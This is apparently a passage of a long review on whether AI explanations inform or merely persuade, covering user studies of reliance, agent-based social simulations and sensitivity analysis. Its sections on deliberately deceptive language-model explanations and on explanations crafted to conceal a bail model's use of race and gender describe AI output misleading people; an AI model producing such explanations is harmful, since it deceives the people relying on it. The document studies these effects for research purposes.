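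*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants who saw a single overall recommendation relied on the AI appropriately 61.8% of the time. Adding an explanation raised this to 63.9%, and also splitting the advice by type of input raised it to 66.9%. The groups differed in how often they followed the AI, but not in how well they distinguished good advice from bad. When participants overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, so following it more often helped. With a less reliable AI, the same explanations could have made decisions worse.

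Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by making half of the AI's answers wrong, so participants could not improve their scores just by accepting more answers. They divided 125 high-school graduates into five groups and gave each person eight hard exam questions in mathematics, physics or chemistry, along with the AI's answers. Participants earned a small bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

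| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning and the one-sided argument persuade without informing, because people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures do not support this for the reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument made people accept slightly more wrong answers, but it increased acceptance of right ones much more. The arguments for and against protected best against wrong answers. With only about 200 judgements per group, though, many of these differences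 could be due to chance. The experiment also lacks the rational benchmark that Guo and colleagues proposed, so it cannot show how much useful information the participants missed.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the model's reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found the reasoning unhelpful. With arguments, participants were more accurate when they found the explanation helpful. Those who saw arguments for and against an answer judged 64% correctly when they found them helpful and 51% when they did not. For the one-sided argument, the figures were 60% and 50%.

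*HIVE* is the best-known older evidence that explanations of wrong answers can convince people. Its 19 studies tested four ways of explaining image classifiers with 950 people. Participants who saw one prediction with its explanation believed 66 to 76% of the right predictions, depending on the method and the set of pictures, and 54 to 67% of the wrong ones (about 60% on average). When the method was the network from Rudin's group that compares parts of birds, participants believed 54% of the wrong predictions, and their judgements of which parts looked alike had no significant relationship to the network's.

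Kim and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations. They hid the names of the possible answers so that people could not use their own knowledge, and without an explanation there would have been nothing to judge. Their result therefore shows that explanations of wrong predictions often look convincing, but not that adding an explanation makes people believe more wrong predictions.

### Explanations designed to mislead

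*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured what an explanation adds to an AI's verdict, using 11,780 ratings of news headlines from 589 people. Participants rated how true a headline seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, received feedback from an AI, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the label "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Both kinds of feedback were sometimes deceptive.

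| | Effect of a deceptive label | Further effect of a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |

The explanations made the deception more effective, but the label alone accounted for roughly 70% of the total effect. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less susceptible. Explanations had less influence when their reasons did not logically support their conclusion, so people responded to some flaws.

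Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations have less room to change ratings that are already close to the truth. The explanations were about the headlines, not about how GPT-3 worked, so the study is evidence that false reasons can persuade, not that people fail to detect unfaithful explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong.

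An older experiment found no such effect on behaviour. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then showed participants the predictions of a supposed AI, which were right half the time. Half of the participants also saw bogus explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Of the 40 people who saw explanations, 7 switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. That difference is not statistically significant, and on average both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

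These participants resisted the bogus explanations without recognizing that they were bogus. Most of those who answered a question about the explanations called them plausible. None pointed out that some explanations mentioned details the AI supposedly had no access to, such as the singer's delivery. Among the 31 people who completed a trust questionnaire, those who had seen explanations reported trusting the AI slightly more.

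Spillner and colleagues suggest that people may have become attached to their first answers, but Danry's participants also answered first, and many changed their minds. The difference may be that people feel more able to judge a song than an unfamiliar news story. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) similarly found that some participants overlooked or dismissed explanations when they felt confident in their own knowledge.

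### Data scientists and planted faults

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who build models read explanations more critically. The researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used a readable additive model, and five used SHAP on an opaque one. The researchers had planted or asked about six common problems. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the predictions jumped at that age.

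Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, about half of whom saw scrambled explanations that showed the least important inputs as the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts did affect their judgment. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions and no less willing to deploy the model. People who saw the additive model read its charts more accurately than people who saw SHAP's, and scrambling its charts lowered confidence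 in the model more than scrambling SHAP's did. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, although even the readable model did not make people reluctant to deploy it. The experiment is six years old, and data scientists may have learned more about these tools since.

### Why unfaithful explanations can convince

One of several mechanisms psychologists have proposed is the "illusion of explanatory depth", described by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people overestimate how well they understand something complex. The data scientists' high confidence fits this, as does a smaller result from *HIVE*, where participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after seeing their scores (from 3.8 to 3.5, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good"). Both results show that people were overconfident, but neither experiment tested whether overconfidence made them accept wrong explanations.

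Explanations may also persuade by their form. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people were more likely to agree to a request if it came with a reason, even a trivial one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports mixed results from later tests of "placebic" explanations of AI, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. In a study of a system that recommended healthy choices, empty explanations changed trust as much as real ones. In another study, they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. But in chess puzzles, people who received explanations they could act on did significantly better in tests than those who received empty ones. An empty explanation may therefore increase trust without teaching anything, and testing people's performance can distinguish it from a useful explanation when asking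 about trust does not.

The best evidence is for a third mechanism, agreement with what people already believe. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, separated this from faithfulness. They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors invented explanations for image classifiers and asked whether they would recommend each classifier. Each explanation had a very high or very low faithfulness score, and highlighted either the part of the image an expert would look at or an irrelevant part. For example, male monarch butterflies have black spots on their hindwings, so a sensible explanation of the label "male" would highlight the spots. The researchers taught this to the students but not to the doctors. They also used chest X-rays, on which the doctors were the experts.

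In both tasks, the experts' trust depended on whether the highlighting matched their knowledge. Laypeople's trust tended to follow the faithfulness score, although not all of those results were statistically significant. Experts were thus more likely to trust an unfaithful explanation that looked sensible. The researchers gave the laypeople the score, so they hadn't detected unfaithfulness by themselves, but the result suggests that a bank could help applicants by reporting how well an explanation did in tests of faithfulness.

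In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found a large effect of the same kind. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust a bail-decision model that relied on race and gender. Each student saw either the model itself or one of three explanations, all of which matched at least 97% of the model's decisions.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
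| Explanation with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with only past jail terms and missed court dates | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The students' comments confirmed that they had looked mainly for race and gender. This was sensible, but the explanations had left both out.

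### When people rely less on wrong answers

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the AI and those that make them consider the evidence themselves. The second kind has more support. It includes presenting arguments on both sides, which the reader has to weigh, and which gave the best protection in Palod's experiment. It also includes "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they see or use the AI's advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance but requires more effort. In an older experiment on food choices, which Danry and colleagues describe, people found it mentally demanding, so they might avoid a system that uses it.

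Sources can help too. In a 2025 experiment that Palod and colleagues cite, a language model's explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced their reliance on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* warns that citations can also increase trust when they give an answer little support, so people have to open a source to benefit from it.

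Greater scepticism does not always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in a language model's answer to evidence from research papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model when they used the interface, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. People can also become too sceptical. Palod and colleagues cite work by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance.

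Letting people ask their own questions may protect them from an explanation that leaves something out. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more participants choose which explanations of the bail model to see, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The test was very small, but this kind of questioning is closer to what a refused applicant needs, because checking the evidence for an answer does not reveal how a model reached it.

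Few experiments measure both how faithful an explanation is and how much people believe it, partly because faithfulness is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to use indirect measures, whose results can vary between tasks and models. Researchers also often evaluate explanations without testing them on people. Kaur and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there had been little evaluation of whether explanation tools help their users. Automatic scores are a poor substitute for testing with people. In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues scored heat maps by how well they located the object in the picture, a common automatic test, and found almost no correlation between these scores and how confident the maps made people in the model's prediction.

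## The same dispute over simulation models in social science

Social scientists were already arguing about convincing explanations before LIME and SHAP existed, but their dispute was about agent-based models. These are computer simulations in which many programmed individuals, called agents, follow rules and together produce a pattern. Supporters think that producing a pattern this way is a large part of explaining it. Critics answer that a simulation can reproduce a pattern without containing its real cause.

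### How mild preferences can divide a city

The best-known example is a model of segregated neighbourhoods that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971, using a checkerboard and coins instead of a computer. It works like this:

1. Treat each square as a house. Place two groups of households, heads and tails, at random, and leave some squares empty.
2. Give every household a threshold. For example, each might want at least a third of its neighbours to belong to its own group.
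3. Pick a household and look at the eight squares around it. If too few of its neighbours belong to its group, move it to an empty square where it would be content.
4. Repeat until nobody wants to move.

Suppose a household has eight neighbours and three of them (37.5%) belong to its own group, so it stays. If one of the three moves away and the house remains empty, only two of seven neighbours (29%) belong to its group, so it moves too. Its departure lowers the share for any members of its group who remain nearby. Having too many similar neighbours never makes a household move, so no opposite process mixes the groups again. The board usually ends up divided into blocks, even though every household would have been happy in a mixed area.

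Arnold (2014), in *What's wrong with social simulations?*, notes that this result holds for thresholds far below one half, and that later researchers found it in many variants of the model. The result refutes the assumption that sharply divided neighbourhoods must come from a strong dislike of the other group. But it does not show what divided any real city, since strong prejudice would produce the same pattern. Schelling saw individual choice as only one possible cause, and probably less important than organised discrimination or economic differences.

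### Epstein's two claims

Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, an essay first published in 1999, gives this approach a motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." In the notation of logic, he writes

(∀x)(¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex)

If nobody has generated a social pattern from the local interactions of individuals, then nobody has explained how it arose. This claim is only about how patterns form. A proof that no household would gain by moving could explain why a divided city stays divided, but not how it became divided.

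Under the formula, growing a pattern is necessary for explaining it, but not sufficient. A set of rules that generates the pattern is only a "candidate explanation", and it may be a poor one. Epstein's example is a mathematical procedure that draws a very realistic fern. It draws the tip, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, then more of the tip, but no real fern grows in that order. If several sets of rules generate the same pattern, he wants researchers to find out which describes individuals most realistically, perhaps through psychology experiments. In 1999 he thought most social sciences would be lucky to have this problem, because they did not yet have even one set of rules that worked.

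Epstein (2008) also argues, in *Why Model?*, that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using a model, but one whose assumptions are hidden and whose consistency nobody has tested. The choice is therefore between implicit and explicit models. Other people can inspect an explicit model, change its assumptions and see what happens. When a sceptic asks whether a modeller can validate their model, Epstein suggests asking the sceptic the same question.

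This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but it does not show that the assumptions are true. Arnold adds that people can state their assumptions without building a model, and that historians test their claims against evidence without one. He also thinks formal models carry their own risks, because a modeller has to put a number on everything, including causes that researchers understand only vaguely, and may leave out causes that are hard to quantify.

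In practice, readers may not be able to inspect an explicit model either. Arnold cites a survey by Heath, Hill and Ciarallo of 279 articles with agent-based models, published between 1998 and 2008. Only 44 (15.8%) included information on where to get the model. Readers can rebuild a model from a sufficiently detailed description, but Arnold notes that some descriptions are not detailed enough.

Many economists object instead that a computer can deliver a result without helping anyone understand it. They think understanding a result means deriving it from a few basic principles. Epstein replies that every run of a program corresponds to a logical deduction, so a simulation is no less deductive than a proof. He is right, but a run covers only one set of starting values, whereas an algebraic proof can cover all of them and may also show why the result holds. A thousand decision trees likewise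 reach their combined vote through exact steps that nobody can follow. Schelling's model is an exception among simulations, because a reader can work through it with a handful of coins and see each move cause the next.

### Growing the history of Long House Valley

The dispute became more specific when modellers tried to reproduce a real history. Farmers whom archaeologists call the Anasazi, ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples, lived in Long House Valley in Arizona until about 1300, when they abandoned it. Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, in *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (2002), simulated the valley from the year 800 onwards. They estimated how much maize each hectare could have produced each year, using evidence such as tree rings and sediments. Then they added households that followed these rules:

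1. Each household has five members, who eat 800 kg of maize a year. It can store up to 1,600 kg.
2. Every April, it adds its stored maize to the harvest it expects, judging by the previous year's. If the total is less than a year's needs, it moves.
3. It takes the nearest free plot that could feed it and settles close by, if possible near water. If there is no such plot, it leaves the valley.
4. Daughters who reach marrying age can start new households, and each household dies out at a set age.

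A household that had 300 kg in storage and expected to harvest 450 kg would be 50 kg short of the 800 kg it needed, so it would look for another plot.

An earlier version of the model had produced far too many people. When the researchers changed the households' characteristics to reduce the population, it collapsed too soon. In the new version, they let households differ in their age at death, the age at which they stopped producing new households, and how often they did so. They also let the average harvest and its variability change. This gave them eight adjustable numbers, which they set so that the simulated population came as close as possible to the archaeological estimates. One of their measures of the difference was

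Σ |sₜ − hₜ|

where sₜ is the simulated number of households in year t, hₜ is the estimated number, and the sum runs over all the years.

The best run followed the rise and fall of the population fairly closely, though it had too few households in the first 200 years and too many just after 1100. This match did not validate the model, because the researchers had tuned the model to the same population estimates, and validation requires observations that were not used to build or tune it. The simulated settlements also moved north, as the real ones had. That is better evidence, because the tuning had used only the total population. But the match with the actual settlement sites varied from year to year, and many other rules could also have produced a move towards the most productive land.

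The model also failed to reproduce the end of the settlement. In the simulation, a smaller population stayed on after 1300, mostly in the north. Axtell and colleagues infer that the environment alone did not drive everyone out, and that social factors led the remaining people to leave with the others. They suggest that the number who could have stayed indicates how strong those factors were. This inference depends on the model being right about how much food the land produced after 1300, and the researchers had tuned the harvest to fit the population. They also mention other possible causes, such as disease among malnourished people. Still, the failure may be more informative than the fit, because it persisted after the tuning and pointed to something missing from the model.

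### What produced the fit?

In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model and found that its success depended on two numbers that adjusted how many households the valley could feed. To see how much the households' behaviour added, he compared the full model with an estimate in which the population always equalled that limit. The full model fitted the archaeological record only modestly better.

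The role of the harvest is easy to see from the formula for a plot's basic yield:

yield = y × q × H

Here y depends on the type of land and the year's weather, q is the quality of the particular plot, and H is a setting that raises or lowers every harvest. *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* lists y as 821 kg for northern land in an ordinary year. With the original setting of H = 1, a northern plot with q = 1 could just feed a household, which needs 800 kg. The best fit for the full model had H = 0.56, which reduces that plot's yield to about 460 kg, so only unusually good plots could support a household. Janssen also fitted the estimate that leaves out household behaviour and got almost the same setting, 0.54 or 0.56 depending on the measure of fit.

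This comparison serves the same purpose as the null models that researchers use to test explanations of neural networks. The estimate includes no decisions about when to move or where to settle, yet it fits almost as well as the simulation, so the simulation's fit is weak evidence about how the Anasazi made those decisions. The result still suggests that changes in the valley's food supply could account for much of the rise and fall in population, but a modeller could have made that claim without simulating any households.

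### How it might have happened and how it did

The philosopher Grüne-Yanoff, in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* (2009), uses the same model to argue that such simulations show only how a history might have come about. He compares the model with a car-crash simulation, in which engineers divide the car into small cells, measure the material in each one, and use well-confirmed laws of motion to calculate how the force travels through them. This lets them explain why a particular part of the windscreen broke. Explaining the valley's history in the same way would require well-confirmed rules for how its farmers behaved.

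Grüne-Yanoff doubts that anyone could confirm those rules. Nobody can observe the farmers, and they left no documents about how they made decisions. The modellers relied on studies of later Pueblo groups and other farming societies, but small farming societies differ widely in how much their members share and cooperate. Experiments on living people would have the same problem. Researchers would also have to show that people follow the same rules when settling an empty valley, when land becomes scarce, during a slow decline and in a final collapse, and if they could run experiments in all those conditions, they would hardly need the simulation.

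Grüne-Yanoff accepts that a possible explanation is a step towards the real one when there are two or three possibilities, because researchers can then look for evidence to decide between them. But he thinks a simulation with many adjustable numbers and rules has thousands of possible versions, so finding one that fits brings researchers no closer to an answer.

His evidence for this is weaker than he suggests. He writes that Axtell and colleagues got similar results when they simulated individuals instead of households, but they had only described this as possible future work. Their tables give his point more limited support. Households died out at ages between 26 and 32 in the best single run by one measure, and between 30 and 39 in the best run by another, yet the population curves looked very similar. Janssen's comparison supports him more strongly, because it produced nearly the same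 fit without any household decisions.

Grüne-Yanoff still thinks a simulation can be useful by showing what function must be performed, even if it does not identify what performs it. His example is an early climate model based on accepted physical laws, which produced realistic winds for about four weeks and then became chaotic. The modellers stabilised it by assuming that the atmosphere never loses kinetic energy, which is false because friction turns some of it into heat. The false assumption could not reveal the real cause of the stability, but it showed that the model lacked something to dampen its fluctuations. By this standard, a good analysis breaks a complicated behaviour into simpler ones of a different kind. A rule that emigrants prompt others to leave with them could empty the simulated valley, but it would do little more than restate the exodus.

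Defenders of agent-based modelling object that Grüne-Yanoff's demand for well-confirmed rules and a complete causal history would rule out causal explanations throughout social science. Historians never have full information about why people acted as they did. The defenders propose a weaker standard, under which an explanation has to identify the people or things involved and how their activities produced the outcome. On this view, risky mortgage lending can explain a financial crisis even if no one has traced every loan.

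The weaker standard seems more reasonable, since few explanations are complete. It still requires evidence that the activities took place and made a difference. For the financial crisis, there are records of the loans. For the valley, there is good evidence about the harvests but much less about how households responded to them.

### Models that nobody could test

Arnold thinks some simulations avoid this problem. He considers Schelling's model scientifically useful because researchers can test it. They can ask residents how many neighbours from another group they would accept, and observe whether people move when the number exceeds that limit. The answers need not be precise, because the model's result barely changes across a wide range of thresholds.

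Research on American neighbourhoods has since cast doubt on the model's main assumption. Arnold cites work by Ellen suggesting that residents respond less to who lives near them now than to who they expect will live there later. White residents' fear of ending up in an all-black neighbourhood was especially important. Arnold concludes that the model is in this sense falsified. The general result might still hold, since Schelling thought that such expectations would make segregation worse, but he did not investigate this. A city trying to prevent segregation would still need to know which version was right, because reassuring people about the future would help only if they were acting on their expectations.

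Arnold's example of a failure begins with the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who studied cooperation with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates or cheats. Both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does best by cheating while the other cooperates. Axelrod ran two tournaments in which programs that people submitted played the game repeatedly against each other. Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move, won both. Axelrod drew general lessons from this, for example that successful strategies start by cooperating and are willing to forgive.

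Arnold objects that a change in the game's details can overturn each of these lessons. For example, suppose two cooperating players get 3 points each, two cheating players get 1 each, and someone who cheats a cooperating player gets 5 while the victim gets 0. Over n rounds against Tit for Tat, a player who always cheats earns 5 + (n − 1) points and one who always cooperates earns 3n, so cooperation does better if the game lasts more than two rounds. If two cheating players instead get 2.9 points each, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation does better only if it lasts more than 21 rounds.

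In real situations, researchers usually cannot measure these points. Axelrod applied his theory to the First World War, when opposing soldiers on quiet parts of the western front avoided killing each other. Nobody can say how many points a soldier gained from a quiet day, or whether the situation was a prisoner's dilemma. The theory also did not explain why these truces arose in some places and not in others. Arnold thinks it added nothing substantial to Tony Ashworth's existing historical account. If he is right, this counts against a strict reading of Epstein's motto, because Ashworth explained how the truces arose without growing them in a simulation.

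Biologists made the most serious attempt to test the theory. When a predator approaches a shoal of sticklebacks, one or two fish sometimes swim out to inspect it. In 1987, Milinski concluded from experiments that pairs of fish were playing Tit for Tat, each turning back if the other fell behind. After a long controversy, researchers abandoned this explanation. Ten years later, Milinski and a co-author treated it as an open question whether the fish were cooperating at all. Meanwhile, other researchers published many more simulations of the same game. Arnold complains that most of them based their work on earlier models rather than on observations of animals or people.

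The survey by Heath and colleagues suggests that missing validation was a wider problem. They checked whether articles had validated a model's mechanisms against the real ones and its results against real data. In 65% of the articles, at least one kind of validation was missing or incomplete. These figures do not justify Arnold's inference that most of the models are probably useless. As he acknowledges, a simulation can be useful as a thought experiment without matching any data, and Schelling never validated his own model. The survey also ended in 2008, so it does not show how modellers work today.

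### A new purpose needs a new justification

Whether a missing test matters depends on the model's purpose. A simulation can serve at least seven purposes, each with different requirements.

| Purpose | What the modeller has to show |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The model has repeatedly been right about data the modeller did not know |
| Explanation | Plausible mechanisms lead to the observed outcome, and do so under more than one very special set of conditions |
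| Description | Its parts correspond, in documented ways, to a particular case |
| Theoretical exposition | Thorough testing reveals how its mechanisms behave in general |
| Illustration | It makes an idea clear or shows that something is possible |
| Analogy | It suggests a useful way of thinking, without a fixed link to data |
| Social learning | The people who build it together come to understand each other's views |

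Schelling's model works as an illustration because one example is enough to refute the claim that segregation requires strong prejudice. Axelrod's tournaments work best as an analogy. The model of Long House Valley is meant as an explanation, so unlike the other two, it needs evidence about its mechanisms.

People often reuse a model for a purpose it has not been shown to serve. In 1972, researchers working with the Club of Rome published a model of the world economy to illustrate how delayed feedback between growth and resources could lead to a collapse. They wrote that its graphs were not exact predictions, but many readers took them as predictions and criticised them as such. The researchers were partly responsible for this, because they also said the model was ready to be of some use to decision-makers.

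The same distinction applies to attributions. As Sullivan argues, an attribution that is accurate enough for an engineer looking for bugs may not be good enough for an applicant who wants to know why they were refused.

### Where the two disputes are alike

Several mechanisms could have produced the valley's population curve, and the tiny XOR network likewise has tens of thousands of possible explanations. Epstein and Méloux would both advise looking for evidence beyond the fit. Choosing the simplest candidate is not enough in either case. An estimate based only on the food supply is simpler than a simulation of households, but its simplicity does not prove that the households' decisions made no difference.

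Simulation output, like an explanation of a fitted model, can also be more convincing than the evidence behind it. Axtell and colleagues displayed a moving map of the simulated settlements next to a map of the real ones so that people could compare them. Such a display helps a modeller notice mistakes, but it also looks like a recording of real events. Arnold warns that an unvalidated model can give a false impression of understanding. Watts similarly complains that sociologists accept an explanation because it makes sense. However, Arnold cites no experiment that measures the effect, so there is better evidence that explanations of fitted models mislead people than that simulations do.

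In both fields, researchers also treat illustrations as evidence. A modeller may go from saying that mild preferences could divide a city to claiming that they did. The business researchers who used SHAP to find out what satisfies hotel guests similarly inferred what mattered to guests from what their model used. Their model at least predicted real outcomes. Many simulations have not been shown to do so, so treating them as evidence is harder to justify.

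### Where the comparison breaks down

The main difference is that a modeller writes a simulation's rules, so anyone with the code can read exactly what each agent does. In a fitted model, a learning algorithm sets the rules, and an explanation has to recover them.

| | Simulation | Opaque fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the rules come from? | A person wrote them | An algorithm learned them from data |
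| Can people read the rules? | Yes, if they have the code | Usually not |
| Can researchers experiment on the model? | Yes | Yes, if they have access to it |
| Can they experiment on the real process? | Rarely, and never for a vanished society | Sometimes |

A critic of the valley model can therefore concentrate on the inference from the model to the world, whereas a critic of an attribution must first ask whether it describes the model. The engineer can test this by altering the bank's software and observing what it does, but researchers cannot increase the rainfall in Arizona in 1150 and count the households that stay. The difference is smaller for living people, since researchers can ask them about their decisions and sometimes run experiments.

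This difference also means that Epstein's defence of explicit models supports readable models much more than post-hoc explanations. Anyone can see and dispute the points on a scorecard. An attribution is explicit too, but it leaves the assumptions inside the model hidden, so two banks with different penalty rules could send applicants the same attribution.

The published description of a simulation's rules may not match its code. Janssen found that the article on the valley seemed to describe households using up their maize monthly, while the code worked in whole years, and he followed the code. Even a reader who knows every rule may not foresee what the rules will do together. Few people would guess from Schelling's thresholds that the board will divide, and Axtell and colleagues had to try many settings to learn how their own model behaved. So a modeller may have to experiment on a simulation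 much as an engineer experiments on a fitted model.

### When a language model plays the agents

Some researchers now build simulations that use a language model to choose what each agent does. In a version of Schelling's model, the program would give the language model a written description of a household and its neighbours, and the output would determine whether the household moves. This is attractive because the agents can respond to things for which nobody wrote a rule, such as a rumour that a school will close. But the simulation then has the weaknesses of both kinds of model, since nobody can read the learned rules its agents follow and the result may still be wrong about the people it represents.

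Suppose the simulated city divides into two groups. The language model may have learned from its training text how real people feel about their neighbours. It may instead be repeating stereotypes about the groups named in the prompt, or following a pattern it knows from descriptions of Schelling's model. If the researcher asked the agents why they moved, they would probably give sensible reasons, such as schools, safety or friends. But like a language model's other explanations of itself, those reasons might not be the real ones. A transcript of believable conversations would not show why the city divided either.

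The researcher can still experiment on the agents by changing one neighbour at a time, asking the question many times, and recording how often the household moves. If it moves in 5% of runs when four of its eight neighbours belong to its group and in 60% when only two do, the researcher has found something like Schelling's threshold. The researcher can also replace the names of the groups with invented ones. If the city no longer divides, the result depended on what the language model had learned about the real groups.

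These tests support claims about the language model. To support a claim about a city, the researcher would also have to compare the agents' decisions with those of its residents, preferably using data the language model could not have seen in training. That comparison is impossible for Long House Valley because the farmers left no written account of their decisions. Simulated households would therefore have to rely on what other people have written about similar farmers.

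## How to tell exposed assumptions from persuasion

Epstein argued that explicit models are better than implicit ones because other people can inspect and change their assumptions. But a reader also needs to know which assumptions the result depends on, and a long list may not show that. If a bank published every line of its lending software, most applicants still could not tell whether paying off a debt would have got them the loan.

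### A test for readers

An explanation exposes an assumption if it states the assumption, shows what would change if the assumption were false, and lets someone else vary it. If the explanation would be just as convincing when the assumption is false, it only persuades with respect to that assumption.

The letter attributes 5 penalty points to a late payment and 5 to a high debt ratio. Most readers will assume that each problem counts separately. That is true at the second bank but false at the first, which penalises only the combination. Because both banks' letters are identical, the letter only persuades on this point. The first bank could expose the assumption by stating it, reporting that the penalty fell from 10 to 0 when staff removed the debt and reran the model, and giving the applicant a form for trying other changes. The applicant would then see that the problems do not count separately.

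The test applies to one assumption at a time. The improved letter exposes the assumption about how the model combines its inputs, but not the assumption that debt makes people default. An assumption that passes the test can still be false, but a reader could find that out.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and it chooses the masculine. A researcher finds a neuron that causes this choice and concludes that the model infers gender from profession. But if every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might only detect men, and the researcher's explanation would sound just as convincing. The researcher can expose the assumption that the neuron detects doctors by predicting that it will respond to a female doctor but not to a male nurse, and then testing both.

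### Good presentation and full documentation

Some explanations are both faithful and attractive. Suppose the second bank adds a clear chart and a friendly summary to its letter. The chart would look just as good if the assumption were false, so part of the letter's appeal is persuasion. That does no harm if the letter also comes with the form, because the form would reveal the mistake. A clear chart can even help, since an applicant is more likely to notice a contradiction there than in a page of figures.

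Without the form, the letter is still true, but the applicant cannot tell it from the first bank's letter. A faithful explanation may therefore do no more than persuade a particular reader. Nobody can check everything personally, but an independent examiner could vary the assumption and publish the results. The applicant would then be relying on the examiner's test instead of the letter's appeal.

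When nobody can follow a fully documented model, its assumptions are stated and anyone with the code can vary them, but nobody knows which ones matter. The documentation may even discourage people from asking. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, observe that larger models carry more authority and attract less criticism. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* adds that users can rarely verify a model's realism and have to go by how plausible and trustworthy it seems. Someone still has to work out what such a model's results depend on.

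### Sensitivity analysis

Modellers do this with two related techniques. Uncertainty analysis gives each uncertain input a range of values, runs the model many times with values from those ranges, and records how much the results vary. Sensitivity analysis then works out which inputs caused the variation. A common measure for input i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the model's output. The top of the fraction is how much the average output varies as input i changes, and the bottom is the total variation. If the shares of the individual inputs add up to less than 1, the rest comes from inputs acting in combination.

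The analysis distinguishes the two banks' models, which had the same SHAP attribution. Suppose half of all applicants have a late payment and, independently, half have high debt. At the second bank, each problem accounts for half of the variation in penalties. At the first, each accounts for a third by itself, and the remaining third comes from their combination.

It does so only because it varies both inputs together. If an analyst started with an applicant who had neither problem and changed one input at a time, neither change would affect the first bank's penalty. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues complain in *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) that many published analyses ignore such interactions. According to Lo Piano and colleagues, the great majority of sensitivity analyses in economic evaluations of nutrition and public health still change one factor at a time.

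CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London, simulates individuals who meet at home, school, university and work. It is a good test case because Imperial's report of 16 March 2020, which used it to predict deaths under different restrictions, helped turn the UK government towards suppressing the virus. The model has 940 input settings. A team that included Peter Coveney of University College London varied 60 of them in trial runs, with the modellers advising on which to include. The team then selected the 19 that seemed to matter most and ran the model about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

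Medical Xpress (2020) reports that three settings accounted for half of the variation in the results: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and the effectiveness of social distancing. Someone who wants to challenge the forecast can therefore start with these three settings instead of all 940.

The analysis also showed how uncertain the forecast was. In one scenario with strict controls, Imperial had predicted 8,700 deaths. The average over the team's runs was roughly double that, with a small chance of five or six times as many. The inputs typically varied by about 20% of their average values, while the predicted deaths varied by about 61%. The model therefore roughly tripled the uncertainty.

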